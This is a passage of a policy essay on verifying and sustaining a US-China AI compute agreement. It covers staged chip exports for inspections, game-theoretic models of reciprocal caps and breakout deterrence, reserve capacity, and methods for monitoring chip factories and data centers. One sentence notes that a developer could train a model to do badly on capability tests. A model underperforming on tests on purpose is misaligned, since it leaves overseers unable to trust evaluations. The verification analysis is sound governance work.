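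The order of the steps matters. In a staged option that Scher and colleagues consider, states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. They warn that states could use the time to hide chips. Satellites can already detect sites above roughly 10,000 H100s reliably, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Starting with the largest sites would therefore give Washington mostly what it could find out anyway, and leave the sites it could not find until last. The deteriorating evidence in North Korea suggests a remedy, which is to secure sales and production records on the first day, even if inspectors open them later. One possible sequence is:

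| Step | China provides | The United States provides | If China stops here | If Washington stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sealed sales and production records; notice of large chip transfers | the same, plus a first shipment of chips | it keeps one shipment | it has only sealed records |
| 2 | a list of large sites and access to count their chips | the same, plus more chips | it keeps the chips, but Washington keeps the count | it keeps a map of Chinese sites |
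| 3 | inspectors in chip factories | the same, plus regular shipments | its new chips go uncounted again | it knows China's output and its bottlenecks |
| 4 | transfer of small clusters to monitored sites | the same, plus a long-term supply contract | it has a large stock of imported chips | it knows nearly all of China's compute |

China takes its greatest risk at step 2, because the United States could halt the shipments and keep a map that could also help it plan sabotage or air strikes. China would therefore want the American list at the same time, and some of the chips in advance.

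Sending the chips in installments limits how much Washington loses if China breaches the agreement. If Washington sent 400,000 chips at the outset and China then stopped cooperating, Washington would have received almost nothing in return. With eight shipments of 50,000, it risks only one shipment at a time. But China could keep using the chips it had already received. It could probably manage one forbidden training run without them, so the greater danger is that they would help it in a long race.

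Fuel oil was better suited to delivery in installments because North Korea burned it and needed more. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing time in data centers abroad, which Chinese companies have to keep renting. Washington could offer rented time first and deliver chips later, but only to sites that inspectors already monitor.

Small steps may also be too slow. Four steps of six months each, starting in January 2027, would end in January 2029. Eight steps of four months would halve the number of chips at risk in each but last until September 2029. China might meet its ordinary home demand by about 2028, so in both cases its interest in American chips could fade before the exchange ended. The count and the factory inspections should come first. Moving small clusters can wait, as long as they can be traced through the records.

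After the last installment, China would expect nothing more and would have no reason to keep admitting inspectors. Washington would have to keep supplying something China wants for as long as Washington wants the inspections to continue.

### Why Beijing might wait, hurry or renege

China may prefer to hold out for better terms. In September 2025 its internet regulator again told companies not to buy Nvidia chips (ChinaFile, *Chips and Soybeans*). A month earlier, Chinese negotiators had asked Washington to loosen controls that hold back domestic chipmaking, which one insider said would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC" (Semafor, *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks*, 2025). Beijing was turning down American chips that would prolong its dependence and seeking easier access to what it needs to make its own. If it expects its need for American chips to shrink each year, it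 can demand more for admitting inspectors the longer it waits.

But waiting could also hurt China, because American companies may pull further ahead while Chinese ones are short of chips. Beijing would be more likely to accept early inspections if it got something in return that it could not get by waiting, such as access to American sites or a limit on American compute.

A visible deadline could also push China to expand its own chip production faster. By offering chips only until Chinese factories catch up, Washington would show Beijing how much bargaining power those factories will bring. The deadline would probably have little effect on Chinese output as long as memory and chipmaking machines are in short supply.

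Stockpiling is a greater danger. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might build up unmonitored chips beforehand. Drafters can reduce this risk by including past sales in the chip count and by releasing each shipment only after an inspection is completed, rather than on a set date.

China might also repudiate terms it accepted under pressure. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) objects to a draft US export rule, since withdrawn, that would have demanded "one-way" disclosure from chip buyers and might have let American officials inspect data centers abroad. Its examples were in Europe and Southeast Asia, but Beijing would presumably object at least as strongly to inspections in China. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, adds that refusing to bow to foreign powers has given China's self-reliance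 policy legitimacy at home. The essay still favors making rules now, while only about two dozen organizations work at the frontier. An agreement is easier to negotiate and check with so few, but a resentful government would be no more willing to keep it.

Resentment matters less when what a country gave up would take a long time to rebuild. North Korea's two large reactors remained useless whatever its leaders thought of the agreement. China would also have less to resent if its own inspectors visited American sites at every step.

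Beijing also has to worry that the United States will abandon a deal. Some officials in the Bush administration wanted to leave the Agreed Framework before the uranium program gave them a reason. China would therefore want early American concessions that the next president could not quickly reverse, such as chips already running in Chinese data centers.

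## Setting caps that bind both sides and can be answered in kind

A cap on American compute would give Beijing an early concession of the kind it wants. It could also do the main job of a chip cutoff, which is to deter China from exceeding its own cap. Each side would stay under its cap because the other would otherwise lift its own. Making its own chips would not protect China from this threat, since Washington would be lifting its own cap, not withholding chips. The threat works as long as China prefers two capped programs to competing with an uncapped American one, and Beijing can make the same threat to Washington.

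An agreement is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it at every date, given how the others would respond, even without an outside authority. For a pair of caps to work this way, each government must notice a breach in time to respond, and lifting its own cap must restore its earlier position. It must also be willing to lift the cap, even though that restarts a race it wanted to avoid. Finally, both governments must value the coming years enough to pass up a quick gain.

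### Tit-for-tat and the breakout that ends the game

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts numbers on these conditions. Two countries, one six months ahead of the other, agree to stop making AI more capable while they continue safety research. What a country gets depends on what both then do:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other never answers | 3.2 |
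| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

The payoffs assume that surviving is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control is worth 4, split equally unless one country breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both values is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if only one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 under joint restraint, while a country that breaks out successfully gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

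This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets more by advancing, whatever the other does, so without monitoring both advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both held back.

Repeating the game can solve the problem. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against each other. The winner, tit-for-tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. With Gan's payoffs, a country that betrays a tit-for-tat opponent for one round gains 0.7 immediately but loses 1.9 in the next round, when it has to wait while the opponent advances. Cheating is worthwhile only if the country values the next round at less than 37 percent of this one, so even fairly impatient governments would comply.

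Tit-for-tat suits small breaches of a compute cap. If inspectors find 20,000 undeclared chips in one country, the other could switch on 20,000 chips above its own cap until the first gives up the undeclared ones. A false alarm could lead both sides to keep retaliating for a long time, so a draft agreement should let the accused side end the retaliation by opening the suspected site to inspectors.

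A decisive breakout leaves no next round, so in Gan's game the chance of timely detection has to deter cheating, as future rounds do in Axelrod's tournaments. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it escapes detection and 1.0 if it is caught in time, so it prefers the 2.5 from complying once the chance of timely detection exceeds 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. In a repeated game with the same payoffs and a rival that would retaliate forever, it would need to give the next round about 32 percent as much weight as the current one.

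### Why the agreement has a clock

Detection costs money. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings a month that it would produce if someone were cheating. The chance of discovering a breakout within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 percent, the countries need

m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

This monitoring reduces each side's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperating instead of racing increases it by 1.5. Neither side will accept a reduction larger than its gain, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ (1.5 ÷ 27), or about 6.89 months.

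At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. That is twice its six-month lag because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from absorbing what the leader has already discovered, and this source dries up as the gap closes. But Gan assumes that each country's compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret program that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner:

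| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter a breakout would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it gets from racing. Anyone watching only the gap between the two countries' AI systems would miss this, because the gap hasn't changed.

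The date moves a good deal when the terms change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the countries can sustain cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | cooperation never starts |
| The injured side needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The injured side needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
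| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation of a three-year pause, it cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes breaking out less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

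This standard of deterrence is low, since a country that broke out despite the minimum level of monitoring would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Holding its chance of success to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings a month even at the start, three and a half times the most that the countries would pay for. A government that wants protection from a reckless rival as well as a calculating one needs far cheaper monitoring than Gan's baseline.

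### What the model assumes

These dates depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values placed on survival and control. The catastrophe risks in the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the 12-month window for responding to the leader's breakout are also assumptions. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. The monitoring cost covers only resources, not the military secrets inspectors might learn.

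In the model, being overtaken during the pause is also decisive. But in Gan's own simulation, a follower that overtook the paused leader would still lose the later race, because the leader would restart with faster research and reach expert-level AI first. A follower's breakout is therefore as dangerous as the model implies only if a temporary lead can do lasting damage.

Whether the injured side would restart depends on how dangerous it thinks a race is. An agreement of this kind needs governments that fear a race enough to want restraint, but not so much that they wouldn't answer a breakout. Gan also runs the game with the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The leader would then rather keep waiting than answer a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes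 believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and cooperation works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 percent risk instead, the threat is believable from the first day, but restraint is worth so little that cooperation fails almost immediately.

### When the follower has as much compute as the leader

Gan's most important result for a rival that makes its own chips is that a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much compute as the leader and no longer relies on copying. Deterring such a follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which costs more than the countries would pay, so cooperation cannot start. Chinese self-sufficiency would then both end Washington's threat of a cutoff and shorten the time it has to answer a breakout.

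If monitoring cost half what Gan assumes, a window of 3.45 months would be enough for cooperation to begin, but Gan's formula implies that cooperation would last only until about month 4.9. Monitoring would have to cost about a third of what Gan assumes for cooperation to last a year, and less than a fifth for it to last two years.

The problem also appears before the follower reaches parity. With half the leader's compute, and again relying only on its own research, it catches up in 6.0 months, which is still too short at the assumed cost.

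These figures assume that the cheater can run its whole research program in secret. A country under inspection would probably have to use a small part of its chips or risk discovery. Gan's formula, which assumes that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, gives these times for a cheater that starts six months behind at the beginning of the pause:

| Compute the cheater can use, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time if its compute keeps growing | Catch-up time if its compute stays fixed |
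|---|---|---|
| equal | 4.4 months | 5.1 months |
| half | 6.0 months | 7.2 months |
| a quarter | 8.0 months | 10.1 months |
| 1.5 percent | 21 months | 41 months |

The last row uses the share of existing chips that *Introducing Plan A* estimates will stay hidden. Inspections that limit a cheater to a small covert cluster therefore delay the cheater even if inspectors never find the cluster. China could have as many chips as the United States and still need years to catch up in secret, as long as most of its chips were where inspectors could see a forbidden run. But if China could divert its monitored data centers to such a run without anyone noticing, the 4.4-month figure would apply.

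Equal strength has one stabilizing effect. A country that expects a larger share of control after an open race also has more to lose from a catastrophe, so cooperation is worth more to it. If the follower expects 55 percent instead of 50, it needs a window of only 5.39 months, which is still longer than 4.4 months.

If the two countries are equal in capability as well as compute, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. How long cooperation lasts then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, cooperation never starts at Gan's baseline cost. If it takes 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. Nobody has good evidence for choosing among these thresholds.

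### A simpler test of stability

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a second processor that can report what a chip is doing or stop it from breaking agreed rules. To judge whether states would keep an agreement built on such devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simpler model than Gan's. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. Neither side gains by cheating if

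value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to cheat wins < 1

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 and a race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. A state would then need more than a 74 percent chance of winning for cheating to make sense. If winning is worth 2, the figure drops to 56 percent. Under the inequality, cheating is never worthwhile when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 1/(value of winning), which is one in three when winning is worth 1.5. The paper mistakenly prints this threshold as 1/(value of winning).

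Aarne and Petrie expect quick detection to hold a cheater's chance of winning near 50 percent, so two evenly matched states look fairly safe in their model. Gan is less optimistic about such states because detection in Gan's model takes time and money, and evenly matched states have less time for it. The results are compatible if the sealed chips make detection fast and cheap. If they don't, Aarne and Petrie's simpler model obscures the main difficulty by reducing it to a single probability.

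The simpler model also makes compliance look somewhat too attractive. As Aarne and Petrie admit, states would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI, which would make a race that might end in defeat less frightening than the model assumes.

### Equal caps or a ratio

An equal cap on the size of training runs is fairly easy to describe and to defend at home. It lets the country with more chips carry out more permitted runs, test more ideas and serve more customers. Equal caps on chip stocks would be much harder for Washington to accept. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. Matching the two stocks would mean switching off most American chips or letting China's stock grow fivefold while America's stayed the same.

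A ratio fixed at 5 to 1, by contrast, would give Washington plenty of time to answer a breakout, but China would have to stop building chips just as its factories were starting to close the gap. Beijing would also have less to lose if the agreement collapsed. In Gan's game, if the leader expects 60 percent of control after an open race, the follower is more tempted to break out, and the response window has to be at least 11.15 months, up from 6.89. A ratio that favors the leader therefore increases both the time available for a response and the time required. Gan does not link the two effects, so the model cannot be used to find the best ratio.

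Plan A ends up between these positions. Its 2040 split gives the United States 35 percent of the world's compute, China 20 percent and other countries 45 percent, according to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a largely sympathetic critique by the research group Forethought. Forethought worries that if the deal failed, China would have caught up in algorithms and nearly caught up in compute, and would be much better placed to win the race that followed.

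A workable compromise might set the same limit for both countries' training runs and a ratio for their total chips. Each government could tell its public that both sides faced the same rule on dangerous projects, and the ratio would let Washington keep some of its lead. Beijing would want the ratio to narrow as its chip factories improved, so the agreement would need a rule for changing the ratio.

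### Caps on training runs or on chips

A cap on training runs leaves the chips in place, so a country can break it within days and its rival can respond just as quickly. A cap on chip stocks slows both, because breaking it requires building or hiding new hardware, and responding requires restarting factories and waiting for deliveries. The state with more idle manufacturing capacity then has the advantage, and that might be China once it can make its own chips.

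A cap on the size of runs also leaves other ways to make progress. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with more chips could use them to run AI research assistants that find better algorithms, which would in turn produce better assistants. Limiting total data center compute weakens this loop, and it requires tracking the chip supply but no special devices on the chips. They also consider capping what finished models can do, which would match the danger more closely, but a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, and nobody has a dependable way to rule that out.

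Forethought also argues for limiting chips because AI systems could use them to improve their own software faster if the deal broke down. Plan A pauses software progress while compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes software self-improvement five times faster, so it would run 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. A process that would have taken a year could be over in a day, too quickly for most governments to detect a breakout and respond.

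In Gan's model, freezing chip stocks also holds the catch-up time of a follower with equal compute at about 5.1 months. That is too short to deter the follower at the monitoring cost Gan assumes, but it would be long enough, and remain so, if monitoring cost about a quarter less. If stocks keep growing, the same follower can't be deterred for even a year unless that cost falls by about two-thirds.

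The main drawback of freezing chips is that developers would have to get further progress from better software, which spreads to secret projects more easily than chips do. Relying on software may also be less safe. Forethought thinks large models that reason in readable text are easier to supervise than smaller ones whose reasoning people can't read. It still leans toward freezing chips first, because governments could allow more chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy data centers they had built. That argument is stronger for an agreement that has to survive the loss of chip leverage, though China would ask why the freeze should come before its factories catch up. Washington would have to offer something in return, such as a larger Chinese share under the ratio.

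### Keeping capacity in reserve

A state can answer a breakout only if it has chips to answer with. Suppose progress depends simply on chips multiplied by time:

time to make up a head start = head start × cheater's chips ÷ (responder's chips − cheater's chips)

If a cheater has run 100,000 chips for four months, a rival that devotes 200,000 to the response catches up in another four months. With 500,000 it needs one month, and with 100,000 it never catches up. A reserve should therefore be several times larger than the largest cluster inspectors might miss. The reserve chips also have to be already installed and connected to power, because in Gan's example each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months.

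Plan A has a version of this reserve, which Forethought calls "cold storage". Each country's stored compute matches its share before the deal: 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. If the plan's threat to destroy data centers were carried out, China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. China would have little reason to carry out its part of a sanction that left it so far behind. For both sides to be able to use a reserve, it has to leave each better off answering a breach than ignoring it.

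A side could also use the same chips to break out of the agreement. Aarne and Petrie warn that an agreement relying only on verification could collapse suddenly, because both sides would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips. Seals and continuous monitoring would at least reveal immediately if a side opened its reserve.

Locking the chips so that they obey only jointly approved rules would make a sudden breakout harder, but it could also prevent the other side from responding to one. A state that bypassed the locks on its own chips could refuse to approve any change, leaving its rival stuck under the old limits. Some reserve chips should therefore have no lock that the other side controls, or the lock should open automatically after a confirmed breach.

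### Binding companies at home

The US government does not own the laboratories and data centers whose compute it would have to cap. Friedman notes that Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property and constitutional claims, states influence energy supply and construction, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. A president who signed a compute agreement without a supporting law might be unable to enforce the American side. Beijing would have good reason to ask for that law before making a concession it couldn't reverse.

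That law also has to let companies restart quickly. If lifting the cap took a two-month debate in Congress, cooperation in Gan's example would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. Congress could authorize the president in advance to suspend the cap after a finding that China had broken its own. China would worry that the US might invent such a finding as an excuse, so the law should require the government to show China the evidence. American companies would probably welcome a suspension, which makes the threat believable but also means they might lobby for one over a minor breach.

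Washington should be careful about imposing limits before China does. In Gan's simulation of a race, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's own program causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But it raises the worldwide chance of one from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader near the end and gives a racing follower time to reach the same dangerous level. Other rules do better. Setting aside 5 percent of compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety throughout lowers the worldwide chance to 41 percent. Washington could also pass a law early that takes effect only when the Chinese cap does.

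Beijing can probably order its companies to stop with less legal trouble. But outsiders would find it harder to know whether it had privately told a company to continue, and they could not count on a lawsuit or a resignation to reveal it. Each side's cap has to cover chips that its companies rent or own abroad. Otherwise ByteDance and Alibaba, which already train models in other countries' data centers, could exceed China's limit using only chips outside China.

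### Whether the leading state would accept a cap

Many people in Washington see protecting the American lead as the priority. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defense think tank, argues that American and Chinese aims for the world order fundamentally conflict and that technology races are really about politics. On that view, an agreement that slowed both countries would take away an American advantage without removing the reason they compete. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

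Aarne and Petrie's model gives this objection some support. If winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and an equal agreement is worth 1, so the leader should refuse. But the margin is small. A risk above about 17 percent would reverse the decision, and so would terms that made the agreement about 8 percent more valuable to the leader. The follower could offer such terms by accepting a smaller share of chips or more inspections. A leader that is almost certain to win, or that sees little danger in racing, would want much larger concessions.

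The leader also need not give up its lead in a mutual pause. In Gan's model, the gap between the countries stays fixed while both comply, whereas a leader that pauses alone loses its lead after 12 months. The leader can therefore pause for longer if China pauses too. China would accept second place only if it expected to do worse in an open race.

Some Americans support preparing the option. The Institute for Progress reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The institute recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss a slower pace at their September talks. These proposals don't commit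 Washington to a cap, but they weaken the claim that no American constituency would support one.

The leader might also agree under pressure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which an American company automates nearly all remote work while the United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war, and Washington accepts limits that fall mostly on itself, with monitoring mainly at American sites. China might receive older AI models or a share of the economic gains. Such a deal would depend on a threat that could fade or be carried out, which is a poor basis for a long agreement.

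If Washington refused any cap on its overall capabilities, it might still offer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. The United States would promise not to build particular technologies that threaten other states' security, such as a missile defense that could defeat their nuclear deterrents, and would otherwise keep its lead. Leading states would much prefer this to a cap. But the promise would not cover weapons that nobody has thought of yet, and by the time they appeared, China might be too far behind to bargain for anything better. China would therefore have reason to press for a cap on compute now, while its objections still matter.

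## Moving verification from chip supply to data centers

Reciprocal caps deter cheating only if each government detects it in time. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese compute comes from the foreign companies that supplied it. As Huawei and SMIC replace those companies, inspectors will have to gather that information in Chinese factories and data centers, which they can enter only with Beijing's permission. Beijing has always had this problem with American compute, because China doesn't supply the chips that American companies use. It therefore has something to gain from inspections on both sides.

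### What disappears with the foreign supplier

When a rival starts making its own chips, verifiers first lose sales records. Epoch AI works out who owns Nvidia's chips partly from the company's own disclosures, such as its statement that its four or five largest customers bring in about half its data center revenue. It fills the gaps with analysts' estimates and the customers' reported spending. Huawei, whose shares are not publicly traded, reveals far less about who buys its chips.

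The foreign records were never complete. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and much smuggling goes undetected. But Nvidia still knows that it made and sold a smuggled chip, so investigators have somewhere to start. If a Chinese factory leaves a chip out of its books, investigators may never learn that the chip exists.

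Inspectors would also lose trust in security features built into the chip. Many chips already have some, such as secure boot, which lets only approved software start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such features could make each chip keep a log of its work, which might eventually be the most precise evidence available. But the log is only as trustworthy as the chip's manufacturer. The US government would have little reason to believe a log from a Huawei chip, just as the Chinese government has little reason to believe one from an Nvidia chip.

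Taking chips apart would not reliably reveal sabotage. Researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip by changing only the trace elements in its silicon, which adds no circuits and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore recommends designing inspections that don't require either side to trust the other's processors.

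### Choosing which stage to monitor

Governments could monitor chip factories, data centers, training runs or finished models. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that strict control of even one stage can be useful. They favor hardware because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. A 2025 United Nations brief makes the same case for hardware and adds that the compute used to train frontier models had doubled about every six months for a decade. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train weakens the argument from compute growth.

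Where inspectors need to verify compliance depends on what the parties agreed to limit. If they cap chip stocks, inspectors need to count chips at factories and data centers. If they cap training runs, inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, which is much harder. Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about the work done in data centers, but could after about five years of serious effort. One workable scheme would need special monitoring devices in the data centers and a separate computing facility that both sides had checked.

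Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared models and outputs came from the declared work, check that the models have the properties the rules require, account for everything else the known data centers did, and establish that there are no hidden data centers. The paper proposes six layers of evidence for these tasks: security features on chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

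### Counting chips at the factory

Chinese production is concentrated too. SMIC makes most of China's advanced processors and CXMT is becoming its main source of memory, so inspectors would have few sites to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored site would be enough to control new supply today, since governments could stop production at any factory they couldn't track. But they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Only three of the eight proposals they compare include factory inspections.

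Inspectors can easily count the silicon wafers that enter a factory, but the number of working chips that come out depends on the yield, the share of chips that work, which is much easier to misstate. Suppose a factory reports a yield of 35 percent when the true figure is 40 percent. If it declares 1.5 million working chips, it has made about 1.71 million and left some 214,000 out of the count. Inspectors therefore need to watch workers test the chips and destroy the rejects. Counting high-bandwidth memory would provide a partial check, but about half of Huawei's 2026 chips don't use it.

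A secret factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten consider frontier chip factories too large and complex to build covertly, though hiding a factory will become easier if less advanced chips are enough to violate the limits. Even then, a hidden data center would be smaller and harder to find than a hidden factory.

### Finding data centers from outside

Declarations give inspectors something to check. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, in which companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their chips first. Within a year, the declarations cover every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Owners can leave chips out, but a false declaration is easier to punish than silence, particularly if the agreement also treats refusing to answer questions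 as a violation.

Satellites can find the largest sites without anyone's permission. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container.

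Satellite images can expose false statements about construction, though they can't reveal what the chips inside a building are doing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements did not match images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw loads like that. Foreign inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, which in China means they would need the government's cooperation.

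### Checking the work inside

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute hashes, short codes that identify data without revealing it. If anyone changes the data, the code no longer matches.

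In Cankaya's broader design, an inspection would work like this:

1. The taps send hashes of all the traffic to both governments. The owner keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it, and checks that the taps have sent nothing but hashes.
2. The inspecting government later picks some hashes at random. The owner must put the matching data into a sealed computing room at the site.
3. Each government has its own computers in that room. Both sets rerun the sampled work and test whether it followed the rules.
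4. If the two sets agree, a brief result leaves the room. If they don't, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

An owner who can't produce data that match a hash has failed the inspection. If the data match but the rerun gives a different result, the owner may have lied about the work, or a machine may have malfunctioned. Results also often differ slightly between runs because AI chips add numbers in a different order each time. A method called Verde keeps the order the same and gets identical results on several types of Nvidia chip. An agreement would need it to work as reliably on Huawei chips.

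Random sampling catches large violations quickly. If 1 percent of the recorded work breaks the rules, 300 samples have a 95 percent chance of including at least one violation. If only 0.01 percent does, inspectors need about 30,000 samples for the same chance. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so even 30,000 samples is realistic.

Work that never crosses a network tap is a bigger problem. Taps on a data center's outside connections would miss most of the traffic in a training run, which passes between chips inside the cluster. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that these outside taps would cost less than 0.01 percent of what the site cost. Taps on the much faster inside connections would probably have to be installed in stages.

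Power sensors can help fill this gap. Inspectors would estimate how much electricity the declared work should use and compare it with the meter reading. At a site with 100,000 chips, an estimate accurate to within 5 percent could miss undeclared work by the equivalent of 5,000 chips, which would need about 19 months to perform 10^26 FLOP. A cheater could go faster by combining this hidden capacity across several sites, but the traffic between them would have to cross the outer taps. The two methods are therefore much more effective together than alone.

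Nobody had publicly reported a complete system of this kind working in a commercial data center by early December 2026. Cankaya writes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers mostly agree a first version should include declared work, added monitoring devices and a checking cluster that can release very little information. Cankaya wants a system that engineers can install within months for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them.

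### People who know about a violation

Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence need little new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. If 200 people work on a secret project and each independently has a 1 percent chance per year of telling a foreign government, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 87 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. A government could make both figures much lower by watching its staff and punishing their families.

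Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, but they may not be able to share their evidence without exposing how they got it. Beijing could then dismiss an American accusation as an excuse to restart the race, and other governments would have trouble judging who was right.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspection | output of new chips | older chips; how anyone uses them | technically simple, but needs consent |
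| Declarations | what owners admit to having | whatever they leave out | could start immediately |
| Satellite images | sites of about 10,000 H100s or more | smaller or well-hidden sites | already in use |
| Electricity records | large, steady loads | whether AI causes them | usable with the power company's help |
| Network taps | what data entered and left | work that stays inside | parts exist; no complete public pilot |
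| Recomputation | whether sampled work matches its description | unrecorded work | demonstrated on some chips |
| Power sensors on site | roughly how much work the chips did | what kind of work it was | meters exist; good estimates of expected use don't |
| Features on chips | a detailed log of work | sabotage by the manufacturer | some are common, but rivals don't trust them |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | hidden sites and false records | small, loyal teams | available; effectiveness unknown |
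| National intelligence | potentially any violation | whatever the other side conceals well | already in use; hard to prove in public |

### When the cap falls below what inspectors can find

Koopmanschap and Barten define an enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold below which a policy stops working. As the compute needed for a violation falls, they expect the search for hidden data centers to fail first, because smaller sites give inspectors less to look for. Inspectors can still follow individual chips from a factory, or monitor them at a known site, however little compute a violation needs.

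Satellites cannot reliably find sites with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, that many chips perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If training a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP today and the requirement falls threefold each year, then in about two years a site just below that size could train one within twelve months. Such a site could already far exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which about 80 H100s could pass in a year.

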